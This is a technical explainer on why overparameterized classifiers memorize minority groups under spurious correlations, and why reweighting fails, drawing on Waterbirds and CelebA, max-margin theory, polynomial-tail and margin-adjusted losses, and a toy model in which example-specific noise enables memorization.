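The rule that fits the memorization explanation is the narrower one that no man is blond. It has 1,387 exceptions among 68,261 men, and the network still has to use hair to classify women. A rule based on hair alone would have fewer exceptions among men only if it misclassified fewer than 2% of them. If it misclassified 11.3% of them, the average test error of the narrowest CelebA network, it would have about 7,700 exceptions. This is only an illustration, because a larger network could recognize hair colour more accurately.

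Lim and colleagues found predictions that fit this narrower rule. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with ERM on each dataset, then labeled each test group with the network's most common prediction for that group. On CelebA, this "shortcut label" was blond only for blond women, and it agreed with the true label for 99.1% of the data. On Waterbirds, it was waterbird only for waterbirds on water, and it agreed for 98.7%. Both shortcut labels depend on the core feature as well as the spurious one.

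The network correctly classified 40% of blond men and 47% of waterbirds on land, so it did not follow these rules strictly. Over the whole test set, its predictions matched the shortcut labels only slightly more often than the true ones. This is closer to the combined rule in the simulation than to a rule based only on gender or background.

The real datasets also differ from the simulation in their class sizes. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split the evidence for a label into three factors: what the core feature indicates, how strongly an attribute is associated with the label, and how common the label is. They class CelebA as having both spurious correlation and class imbalance. Waterbirds has both, plus an imbalance between the attributes.

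The correlation between label and attribute makes the minority groups much smaller than they would be from the frequencies of each alone. If hair colour and gender were unrelated but kept their frequencies, the CelebA training set would contain about 10,200 blond men, still the smallest group. It actually contains 1,387. In Waterbirds, the same calculation gives about 825 waterbirds on land, but the actual number is 56. The simulation has equal numbers of both labels and both attributes, so its majority fraction depends only on the correlation.

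### Which feature is easier to learn?

The information ratio has not been measured directly in either dataset. In the simulation, the ratio follows from two chosen variances, but a photograph has no separate set of pixels for the bird with a known amount of noise. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024), a study of how to choose a training algorithm for a given dataset, used the same ratio in controlled tasks. For tasks made from CelebA and from online comments, it found no straightforward way to compute the ratio and introduced a substitute.

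*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) gives Waterbirds a core noise of 0% and a spurious noise of 5%. The paper defines noise differently from the simulation, so its figures can't be compared directly with the simulation's, though they seem to contradict it by making the bird the cleaner feature. Core noise is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the core feature is known, and spurious noise is how far the spurious feature departs from what the label would predict. The 5% matches the share of birds on the "wrong" background, so it corresponds to the majority fraction, not to how clearly a picture shows its background. The 0% does raise a difficulty for the count, because a rule based on a perfectly readable bird would have no exceptions. Training would then have to disfavour the bird for some other reason, such as the complexity of that rule.

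In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In artificial data with two features, they made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number, which left its predictivity unchanged. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer could then rely too much on that feature even when it was less predictive than the other. Linear models showed little of this bias. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied more on whichever object was larger. A background could therefore have an advantage over the bird because it fills most of the picture, even if it predicts the label no better.

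The same researchers tested this on images sampled from Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. This accuracy rose again when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. This is good evidence that a ResNet-18 can use the background more easily than the bird, but it gives no number comparable to the information ratio. Their CelebA experiment used attractiveness as the label and smiling as the other attribute, so it does not show whether gender is easier to learn than hair colour.

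Lim and colleagues tried to measure availability on the usual versions of both datasets. Their measure uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix $K$ that describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a list $\mathbf{g}$ of labels, each 1 or −1, availability is

$$A(K,\mathbf{g}) = \frac{\mathbf{g}^\top K\, \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert^2\, \lVert K \rVert_F}$$

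where $\lVert K \rVert_F$ corrects for the overall size of the matrix. The value is high when learning one example also helps with others that have the same label in $\mathbf{g}$. The researchers computed it on 500 random training images and repeated the procedure five times.

After 1,000 training steps with the usual cross-entropy loss, the shortcut label was ahead of the true label by 0.0153 ± 0.045 on Waterbirds and 0.0203 ± 0.0162 on CelebA. The Waterbirds difference is well within the noise. With a squared-error loss, the differences were clearer but still small, at 0.0182 ± 0.0079 on Waterbirds and 0.0258 ± 0.0086 on CelebA. Large differences would be surprising because the two sets of labels disagree on only about 1% of the data.

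Some of the shortcut labels' measured advantage may come from class imbalance. When Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Waterbirds images with smaller birds, the label that depended only on the background was less available than the true label, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background label. The researchers explain that the network first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, which favoured any set of labels with few waterbirds. Their usual shortcut labels also contain fewer waterbirds or blond people than the true labels do.

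Learning speed gives less direct evidence. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reports that, on both datasets, ordinary training fits the examples that follow the spurious correlation faster than the others. But these examples are also more common, so the difference in speed does not show that the spurious feature is easier to extract.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) brings frequency and ease of learning together in one condition. In a simplified model, the network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

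$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ describes how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. If $\alpha$ is the majority fraction, the background in Waterbirds needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. For CelebA, an $\alpha$ of 0.55 would require gender to be nearly ten times as strong as hair colour, but among men alone the required advantage is about 4%. The condition applies to early training, however, and a feature that the network learns first need not dominate once it has fitted every example.

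How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network's starting weights. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. When training started from random weights, the shortcut label, color, was more available than the true label early and late in training, and the network relied on it. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available throughout and the network relied on it more. The training images were the same in both cases, so an information ratio for real photographs would have to depend on the network as well as the data.

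## Why can memorizing the minority be the cheapest way to fit every training example?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed their linear model with noise coordinates to make the rough count of exceptions precise. In this model, memorizing an example has an exact definition, and so does the amount it adds to the size of the weights. A large model can fit its training set in many ways, and long training leads towards the one with the smallest weights. If the minority is small and the core feature is noisy, that solution relies heavily on the spurious feature and memorizes much of the minority.

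### A linear model with separate noise features

As in the simulation, each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. Its input now consists of one core number, one spurious number and $N$ numbers of pure noise:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

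The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = w_{\text{core}}\, x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x_{\text{spu}} + w_{\text{noise}} \cdot x_{\text{noise}}$$

The single core number corresponds to the average of the 100 core numbers in the simulation. The noise features contain no information about the label or the attribute, so they are useless on new examples. Their only effect is to let the model memorize training examples, and the researchers vary how much it can memorize by changing $N$.

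Each noise feature has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/N$, so the squared length of an example's noise vector stays close to $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ as $N$ grows. But the dot product of two examples' noise vectors shrinks, and is typically about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$. With a million noise features, that is about a thousandth of either vector's squared length, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

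The noise weights of the smallest solution are a sum of the training examples' own noise vectors:

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Any other component would make the weights larger without changing any training prediction. The term for example $i$ shifts the output on that example by about $\alpha_i \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and hardly affects the output on any other example, including new ones from the same group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues define example $i$ as memorized if $|\alpha_i|$ is at least $\gamma^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ for a chosen constant $\gamma$. Their proof uses $\gamma^2 = 0.9$, so a memorized example's own noise shifts its output by at least about 0.9.

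### Which of the many solutions does training reach?

When the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, some linear classifier almost certainly gets every training example right, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains. Infinitely many do, so zero training error does not determine the weights.

The training algorithm and the loss determine which way of fitting the training examples the model learns. An example's margin $m$ is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit, but predictions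 depend only on their direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. For a large margin $m$, the loss is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, and the example's influence on the next training step shrinks at the same rate. An example with a margin of 10 has about 150 times as much influence as one with a margin of 15. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. The examples nearest the boundary therefore come to dominate training, which moves the boundary as far from them as possible.

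Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2004 result by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie about logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the model's weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the best weights also approaches the max-margin direction. This result describes the minimum of a training objective, whereas Soudry and colleagues describe the path of an algorithm that trains without a penalty. Weighting the examples changes neither limit, so ERM and reweighting lead to the same classifier.

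The max-margin classifier has the same direction as the solution of

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Finding the maximum-margin classifier therefore means finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes this minimization as how training selects one of the solutions with zero training error.

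### What memorizing an example costs

The cost is easy to derive if the noise vectors are exactly at right angles and all have the same squared length $s$. This is a simplification, since random vectors only come close to it. Let $m_i$ be the margin that example $i$ gets from the core and spurious features alone:

$$m_i = y_i\left(w_{\text{core}}\, x^{(i)}_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x^{(i)}_{\text{spu}}\right)$$

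The example's own noise adds $y_i \alpha_i s$ to this margin. If $m_i$ is already at least 1, the smallest solution has $\alpha_i = 0$. Otherwise the noise has to make up the shortfall, which requires $|\alpha_i| = (1 - m_i)/s$. This adds $\alpha_i^2 s = (1-m_i)^2/s$ to the squared size of the weights, so the total is

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{s}\sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - m_i)^2$$

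This is why the earlier estimate for the simulation squares the shortfall. An example with a margin of −1 from the real features adds four times as much to that estimate as one exactly on the boundary.

In this example, 100 of the 1,000 training examples belong to the minority, $s$ is 1, the core feature has a noise variance of 1, and the spurious feature has no noise. The figures below are calculated from the formula and averaged over the noise in the core feature.

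If the model uses only the spurious feature, every majority example has a margin of $w_{\text{spu}}$ and every minority example has a margin of $-w_{\text{spu}}$. As long as the weight is at most 1, the cost is

$$w_{\text{spu}}^2 + 900\,(1 - w_{\text{spu}})^2 + 100\,(1 + w_{\text{spu}})^2$$

This is smallest at a weight of about 0.80, where it comes to 361. The 100 minority examples account for 324 of that.

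If the model uses only the core feature, the lowest cost is 463. No group has an especially high cost, but the core feature leaves more than two-thirds of all examples with a margin below 1. Of the two extremes, using the spurious feature has the lower cost.

Using both features is cheaper still:

| Solution | Spurious weight | Core weight | Squared size of all weights | Memorized minority examples (of 100) | Memorized majority examples (of 900) | Error on new minority examples | Error on new majority examples |
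|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise features only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 50% | 50% |
| Core feature and noise | 0 | 0.67 | 463 | 20 | 177 | 16% | 16% |
| Spurious feature and noise | 0.80 | 0 | 361 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Both features and noise | 0.68 | 0.56 | 225 | 65 | 19 | 58% | 1.4% |

The columns for memorized examples use the threshold of 0.9 from the proof. The last row is the max-margin classifier. It uses the core feature, which reduces the weight norm needed to fit both groups. But its spurious weight is larger than its core weight, so the two features together give a typical minority example a slightly negative margin. In training, the classifier fits such an example by also using the example's own noise. A new minority example has different noise, so the classifier gets it wrong 58% of the time, which matches the estimate for the simulation.

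On new data with the same proportions, the max-margin classifier has an average error of about 7%, compared with 16% for the solution based on the core feature. It also memorizes the fewest examples of the four classifiers, 84. About 300 majority examples also need a little noise weight, but the average minority example needs about nine times as much as the average majority example.

The error on new minority examples depends strongly on the minority's share of the training set. If the groups are balanced, relying on the spurious feature raises as many margins as it lowers, so the best spurious weight is zero and the error is 16%, the same as for the ideal core rule. The same calculation gives an error of 39% when the minority makes up 20% of the training set, 79% at 5%, and over 99% at 1%.

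As the noise size $s$ grows with the training set fixed, the spurious weight falls to 0.8 times the core weight and minority error falls to 42%, even though larger noise makes it possible to memorize examples with smaller weights. The solution then relies on noise for every example, not just for those that the real features get wrong. In this model, memorization does the most harm when it is possible but requires relatively large weights, because the solution with the smallest overall weights then uses it sparingly.

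### The propositions and the theorem

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues first proved a bound on the weights of each of the two extreme kinds of solution, without assuming exactly orthogonal noise. Both bounds hold with high probability when $N$ is large enough and the core and spurious noise satisfy the conditions of the theorem below.

Proposition 1 concerns solutions that ignore the core feature. At least one of them fits every training example with a margin of 1 and satisfies

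$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are positive constants. The proof gives the spurious feature a weight large enough for every majority example and memorizes each minority example.

Proposition 2 concerns solutions that ignore the spurious feature. If there are at least 100 minority examples, every such solution that fits the training set satisfies

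$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole training set and $\gamma_3$ is another positive constant. A noisy core feature leaves a fixed share of all examples short of the required margin, so the cost grows with every example added.

The bound on the weights therefore grows with the size of the minority for the solution that memorizes it, and with the size of the whole training set for solutions based on the core feature alone. If the minority is a small enough part of the total, the memorizing solution has the smaller weights. The proof uses conservative constants, so when the core noise variance is 1, it guarantees this only for a minority below about 2%. In the worked example, using the spurious feature takes smaller weights whenever the minority is below about 13%.

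The two propositions do not rule out that the best solution combines the features in a way that serves the minority well. Theorem 1 covers all solutions. It assumes that

- the majority fraction is at least $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$;
- the core feature has a noise variance of at least 1;
- the spurious feature has a noise variance of at most $\frac{1}{16 \log(100\, n_{\text{maj}})}$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples;
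- $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$;
- there are at least 100 minority examples.

If $N$ is large enough, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. For comparison, the theorem also covers a model trained with reweighting and no noise features ($N = 0$). When the majority fraction is exactly $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, the core noise variance is 1 and the spurious feature is noiseless, this model's worst-group error is below 1/4 once the training set is large enough.

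The proof of the lower bound starts from the solution in Proposition 1. Its squared norm is about $6.8/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ per minority example, plus a negligible amount for the spurious weight, and the max-margin classifier's squared norm cannot be larger. Each memorized majority example adds at least about $0.81/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. With at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, the max-margin classifier can memorize at most about 0.4% of the majority, which the proof rounds up to 0.5%.

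For nearly all majority examples, then, the two real features must provide a margin of at least about 0.1 on their own. The core feature is too noisy to do this alone, so if its noise variance is 1, the spurious weight must be at least about 1.5 times the core weight. On minority examples, the spurious feature favors the wrong label, which makes the average margin from the real features negative by at least about half the core weight. Noise in the core feature gives these margins a standard deviation of about one core weight. The model therefore misclassifies roughly 70% of new minority examples, though the proof guarantees only 2/3 after small corrections.

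The condition on $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ keeps memorization from requiring too little weight norm. Without it, the spurious weight could make up a large part of the total norm, and the argument that only a limited amount of norm is available for memorization would fail.

### How far the theorem reaches

None of the datasets in the experiments meets these conditions. Waterbirds has 19 majority examples for each minority example, and CelebA has 48 non-blond men for each blond man, both far below the required 2,000 to 1. With at least 100 minority examples, the theorem also requires at least 200,000 majority examples, more than the whole CelebA training set. With that many examples, the spurious feature can have a noise variance of at most about 0.004, so the spurious-core information ratio must be at least about 270, compared with 100 in the simulation.

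The proof uses an even more extreme number of noise features, $N$. It takes $N$ large enough that no two noise vectors have a dot product above $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n^6$. A typical dot product is about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$, so $N$ must exceed $n^{12}$, which is more than $10^{63}$ for the smallest training set the theorem covers.

These conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, and their strict numbers mostly reflect what was convenient to prove. The worked example has a minority of 10% and still produces an error above 50%. At the theorem's limit of 2,000 to 1, the simplified calculation gives a minority error of almost 100%, so the guaranteed 2/3 is also a low estimate. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also compared the linear model with the simulation's random-features model, after matching the noise in the core and spurious features. Their worst-group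 errors agreed once both models were overparameterized.

The comparison with small models is a more serious limitation. A model without noise features has nothing to memorize with, and it receives the core and spurious features already separated. With unlimited data, reweighting gives the spurious feature a weight of exactly zero, and worst-group error is 16%. The small models in the simulation had to extract both features from random combinations of the input, and the smallest did badly. The theorem also does not cover intermediate values of $N$, so it does not show that error rises steadily as a model gets larger.

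The contrast also depends on reweighting, because without it even the model with no noise features would do poorly on the minority. At a ratio of 2,000 to 1, the rule that minimizes the average logistic loss gives the spurious feature nearly four times the weight of the core feature and misclassifies more than 99% of minority examples. As in the experiments on photographs, memorization only removes the benefit of reweighting.

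The argument is also limited because it assumes a linear model. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the max-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* (2026) cites their finding that margins kept growing in small image networks after the networks had fitted the training data, which supports the idea that deep networks also tend towards large margins. But a deep network has to build its features from the same weights whose size the argument measures. It isn't given ready-made core and spurious numbers or separate noise coordinates, so the formula for how much weight memorization requires doesn't carry over.

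The model leaves out differences in how easily a network can extract each feature. In the worked example, the core and spurious weights together contribute less than 1 to a total of 225, so a feature that needed a somewhat larger weight would be at hardly any disadvantage. The result depends only on how many examples each feature leaves short of the margin, and by how much. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious feature need not be the less noisy one in real data. If the core feature were noise-free, a weight of 1 on it would fit the whole training set, and the total would be only 1.

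### Why reweighting has no effect in the limit

The cost formula contains no group weights, because the max-margin problem only asks whether every example has a margin of at least 1.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this simply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The copies lie in the same place, so they don't move the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest points. Xu, Ye and Ruan had already proved that weights that are not whole numbers don't affect the boundary either, and extended the result to some nonlinear networks.

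The exponential tail explains why the effect of the weights fades during training. For large margins, an example with weight $v$ contributes

$$v\, e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln v)}$$

so the weight acts like a fixed reduction of the example's margin by $\ln v$. For the 62-fold weight of waterbirds on land, the reduction is $\ln 62$, or about 4.1, which is a large difference early in training. But as margins grow without limit, a fixed difference of 4.1 becomes negligible in comparison.

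The effect of reweighting can take a very long time to become negligible. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the max-margin direction typically shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. In the simplest case, the margins of the nearest examples grow roughly like $\log t$, which is only about 14 after a million steps, so a difference of 4.1 would still be noticeable. Soudry and colleagues also point out that other training algorithms, such as the widely used Adam, lead to different limits. The theory therefore predicts only that the effect of reweighting weakens as training continues past zero error, not that it is exactly zero in a real training run.

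The random-features models trained on Waterbirds came close to the prediction, since reweighting hardly lowered worst-group error in those with zero training error.

### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail is to blame, not overparameterization as such. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so that for large margins the loss falls roughly like $1/m^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant (unrelated to the noise weights above). For a linear classifier, gradient descent then converges to the direction

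$$\hat{\theta}_\alpha = \arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1} \sum_i \frac{v_i}{\left(y_i\, x_i \cdot \theta\right)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, x_i \cdot \theta > 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here the weights $v_i$ remain in the limit. Doubling every margin divides every term by the same factor, so a heavily weighted example keeps its relative importance, and the classifier gives it a larger margin.

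They proved that this can improve accuracy in a setting with one common and one rare class but no spurious feature. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau$ times as many examples in the common class, the error on balanced test data goes to zero as the training set and the number of dimensions grow together, provided that the classes are far enough apart. The max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. The proof requires weighting the rare class by about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. In this setting, the rare class's total influence on training grows only with the cube root of its weight, so a weight of $\tau^3$ is needed to offset having $\tau$ times fewer examples.

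Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on a 2% sample of CelebA that contained only 33 blond men. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks past 100% training accuracy, without regularization, and repeated each setting ten times. They measured average accuracy on a test set with 180 pictures from each group. Weighting the examples made little difference with the usual cross-entropy loss, but it raised accuracy significantly with the polynomial loss, and squaring the weights raised it further. They report that the weighted polynomial loss also had the best worst-group accuracy of the losses they tried without group DRO.

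Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change the required margins instead. Their loss for an example from group $g$ is

$$\ell = \omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g\, y f(x)}\right)$$

where $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is a constant added to the exponent, and $\Delta_g$ multiplies the model's output. They proved for linear models that $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$ have no effect in the limit, because both amount to a fixed shift of the margin. The factor $\Delta_g$ does have an effect, since it scales the margin however large it gets. Halving it for one group doubles the margin which that group's examples need.

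In the linear model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, memorizing minority examples takes larger weights when those examples must be fit with a larger margin. In the worked example, if the minority margin must be about five times the majority margin, the smallest weights that meet both margins no longer use the spurious feature. The error on new minority examples then falls from 58% to 16%, even though the model still fits every training example.

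On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues chose multiplying factors that correspond to a margin about 3.5 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks for 300 passes through the data and averaged ten runs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with only the added constants (a difference within the variation between runs), 75.4% with only the multiplying factors, and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2% alone and 79.9% with the multiplying factors.

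Early in training, when the outputs are still near zero, a small $\Delta_g$ reduces the group's influence, so the factors at first put the minority at a disadvantage. Kini and colleagues include the added constants to counteract this and speed up training.

Both sets of experiments are consistent with the theory's explanation of why reweighting fails. But the researchers measured accuracy, not how much the networks memorized, so the experiments don't show whether the gains came from less memorization of minority examples, as they do in the linear model.

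## Can a model memorize the minority when the core feature is free of noise?

The linear model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues relies on the spurious feature because the core feature is noisier, which they acknowledge need not be true of real data. Waterbirds looks like an exception, since a person can usually tell a gull from a woodpecker whatever the background. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that the bird's body fully determines the label in Waterbirds, and that hair colour does in CelebA. If so, a network could fit the whole training set without memorizing any examples.

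Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use an example with only four distinct points to show why failure is then hard to explain. The core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is either $B$ or $-B$, usually with the same sign as the label. Let $c$ be the core feature's contribution to every margin, and $u$ the spurious feature's contribution to the margin of a majority example. On minority examples the spurious feature contributes $-u$, so a margin of at least 1 in both groups requires

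$$c + u \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c - u \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions have $c = 1$ and $u = 0$, no matter how large $B$ is or how rare the minority is. The max-margin classifier therefore does not use the spurious feature.

However, a max-margin classifier did fail when they replaced the four points with pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They turned each picture into enough random features for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly, then added one more number, $B$ or $-B$, as a stand-in for background colour. In the test set, this number never matched the label. Test accuracy was lower when the number matched the label more often in training.

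Nagarajan and colleagues attribute such failures to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation creates in the data. They report that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in easy tasks with neither skew.

### A toy model with details peculiar to each example

Bayat and colleagues studied one thing that the four points lack, which is detail that differs from one example to the next. In their toy model, each input consists of a core number, a spurious number multiplied by a factor $\gamma$, and $d$ numbers of noise:

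$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon), \qquad x_y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_y^2), \quad x_a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_a^2), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\epsilon^2 I_d)$$

They compare this to telling cows from camels, where $x_y$ is the animal, $x_a$ is grass or sand, and $\epsilon$ is irrelevant pixels that vary between pictures. In their illustration, $\gamma$ is 5, and the core feature is fully correlated with the label. The spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples.

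The factor $\gamma$ makes the spurious feature faster to learn, much as Hermann and colleagues made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the effect of $\gamma$ is squared. The first training step increases the spurious weight in proportion to $5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 4$ and the core weight in proportion to 1. The spurious input is also five times as large, so the spurious feature initially affects the output 20 times as much as the core feature.

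### Training with and without the noise

Bayat and colleagues first trained a model with ERM on inputs that had no example-specific noise. The model began by relying on the spurious feature and soon classified nearly all majority examples correctly. The loss on those examples was then small, so further training was influenced mostly by the minority examples, which the model still got wrong. The model could reduce their loss only by giving the core feature more weight relative to the spurious one. It eventually did this and classified new examples from both groups correctly.

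They then added the noise and trained again. The model again learned the spurious feature first and got the minority wrong, but it could now also reduce the loss on a minority example by adjusting the weights on that example's own noise. Training accuracy on the minority rose to 100% while the boundary still depended mainly on the spurious feature. The model then had almost no loss left to reduce by learning the core feature. It misclassified new minority examples because their noise was different.

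A rough calculation for a linear model shows when noise fits the minority faster than the core feature does. The squared length $s$ of an example's noise vector is now about $\sigma_\epsilon^2 d$. A training step on one minority example raises that example's margin by 1 unit through the core weight and by $s$ units through the noise weights. All minority examples raise the same core weight, so one step on each of 100 examples raises each example's margin by 100 units through that weight. The change to the noise weights from each step raises only that example's margin, but if $s$ is 1,000, the margin still grows ten times as fast through the noise weights as through the core weight.

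Bayat and colleagues also varied the noise in a regression task without a spurious feature. One core number determined the target, apart from random errors in the training labels, and they trained every model until its loss was below $10^{-6}$. At a noise level $\sigma_\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$, the model learned the true relationship and used the noise only to fit the label errors, which did no harm on new inputs. At $10^{-3}$, it learned the relationship only partly and fitted the rest through the noise. With no noise, it could fit the label errors only by changing its predictions sharply from one training point to the next, and it generalized very badly. A small amount of example-specific noise can therefore be useful because it lets a model fit label errors without distorting what it has learned, though the toy model of cows and camels has no label errors to fit.

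### When memorizing takes smaller weights than using the core feature

The earlier formula also applies here, where we again assume that the noise vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. For simplicity, we also assume that the core and spurious features have no noise of their own.

A core weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1, so using the core feature alone costs 1. A spurious weight of 1/5 gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1. Each of the $k$ minority examples then needs another 2 from its own noise, which adds $2^2/s$ to the squared size of the weights. The total is

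$$\frac{1}{25} + \frac{4k}{s}$$

With 100 minority examples, this comes to 0.44 if $s$ is 1,000 and 4.04 if $s$ is 100. The figure for memorizing is lower than that for using the core feature in the first case and higher in the second, although the groups and the two real features are the same. The two figures are equal when $s$ is about 417, roughly four times the number of minority examples.

The max-margin classifier can combine the core feature, the spurious feature and the noise, and its total is smaller than either of these. The table gives the calculated result for 900 majority and 100 minority examples.

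| Squared noise length | Cost of core feature alone | Cost of spurious feature and memorizing | Cost of best combination | Core contribution $c$ | Spurious contribution $u$ | New minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.04 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.17 | All correct |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | All wrong |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | All wrong |

For the best combination, the change occurs at an $s$ of about 470. It is abrupt in this idealized model because all minority examples have the same core and spurious values, and a new example's noise does not affect its prediction.

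The scale of the spurious feature also matters. If $\gamma$ is 1, the core feature contributes at least as much as the spurious feature for every value of $s$, so the classifier never gets the minority wrong. With 90% agreement, $\gamma$ has to exceed about 1.12 before any amount of noise can make the classifier fail. Rescaling every input to the same variance, a routine step in data preparation, would therefore remove the problem from this linear model. A photograph, however, has no single number for the background that could be rescaled.

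For the 240 minority pictures in Waterbirds, the formula with a $\gamma$ of 5 would require a squared noise length about 1,000 times the squared size of the core feature. It is hard to say whether real photographs contain that much detail, since a network does not receive the bird, the background and everything else as separate numbers.

### What Theorem 2.2 proves

Bayat and colleagues support the two training runs with a theorem about a linear model trained with ERM and a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of its weights. It describes a limit in which the number of training examples $n$ grows without bound. The penalty shrinks to zero, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. Under these conditions the theorem makes three claims:

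- the model classifies every training example correctly;
- if the example-specific noise shrinks to zero, the model relies only on the core feature and classifies new examples correctly;
- if the noise does not shrink to zero, and two further conditions hold, the model predicts the spurious attribute for almost every new example.

The further conditions are

$$d \gg \log n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon \sqrt{d/m}$$

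where $m$ is the expected number of majority examples. According to Bayat and colleagues, the first makes the noise vectors nearly orthogonal, and the second ensures that the model learns the spurious feature faster than anything else. A model that always predicts the attribute scores 0% on new minority examples and 50% on their balanced test set.

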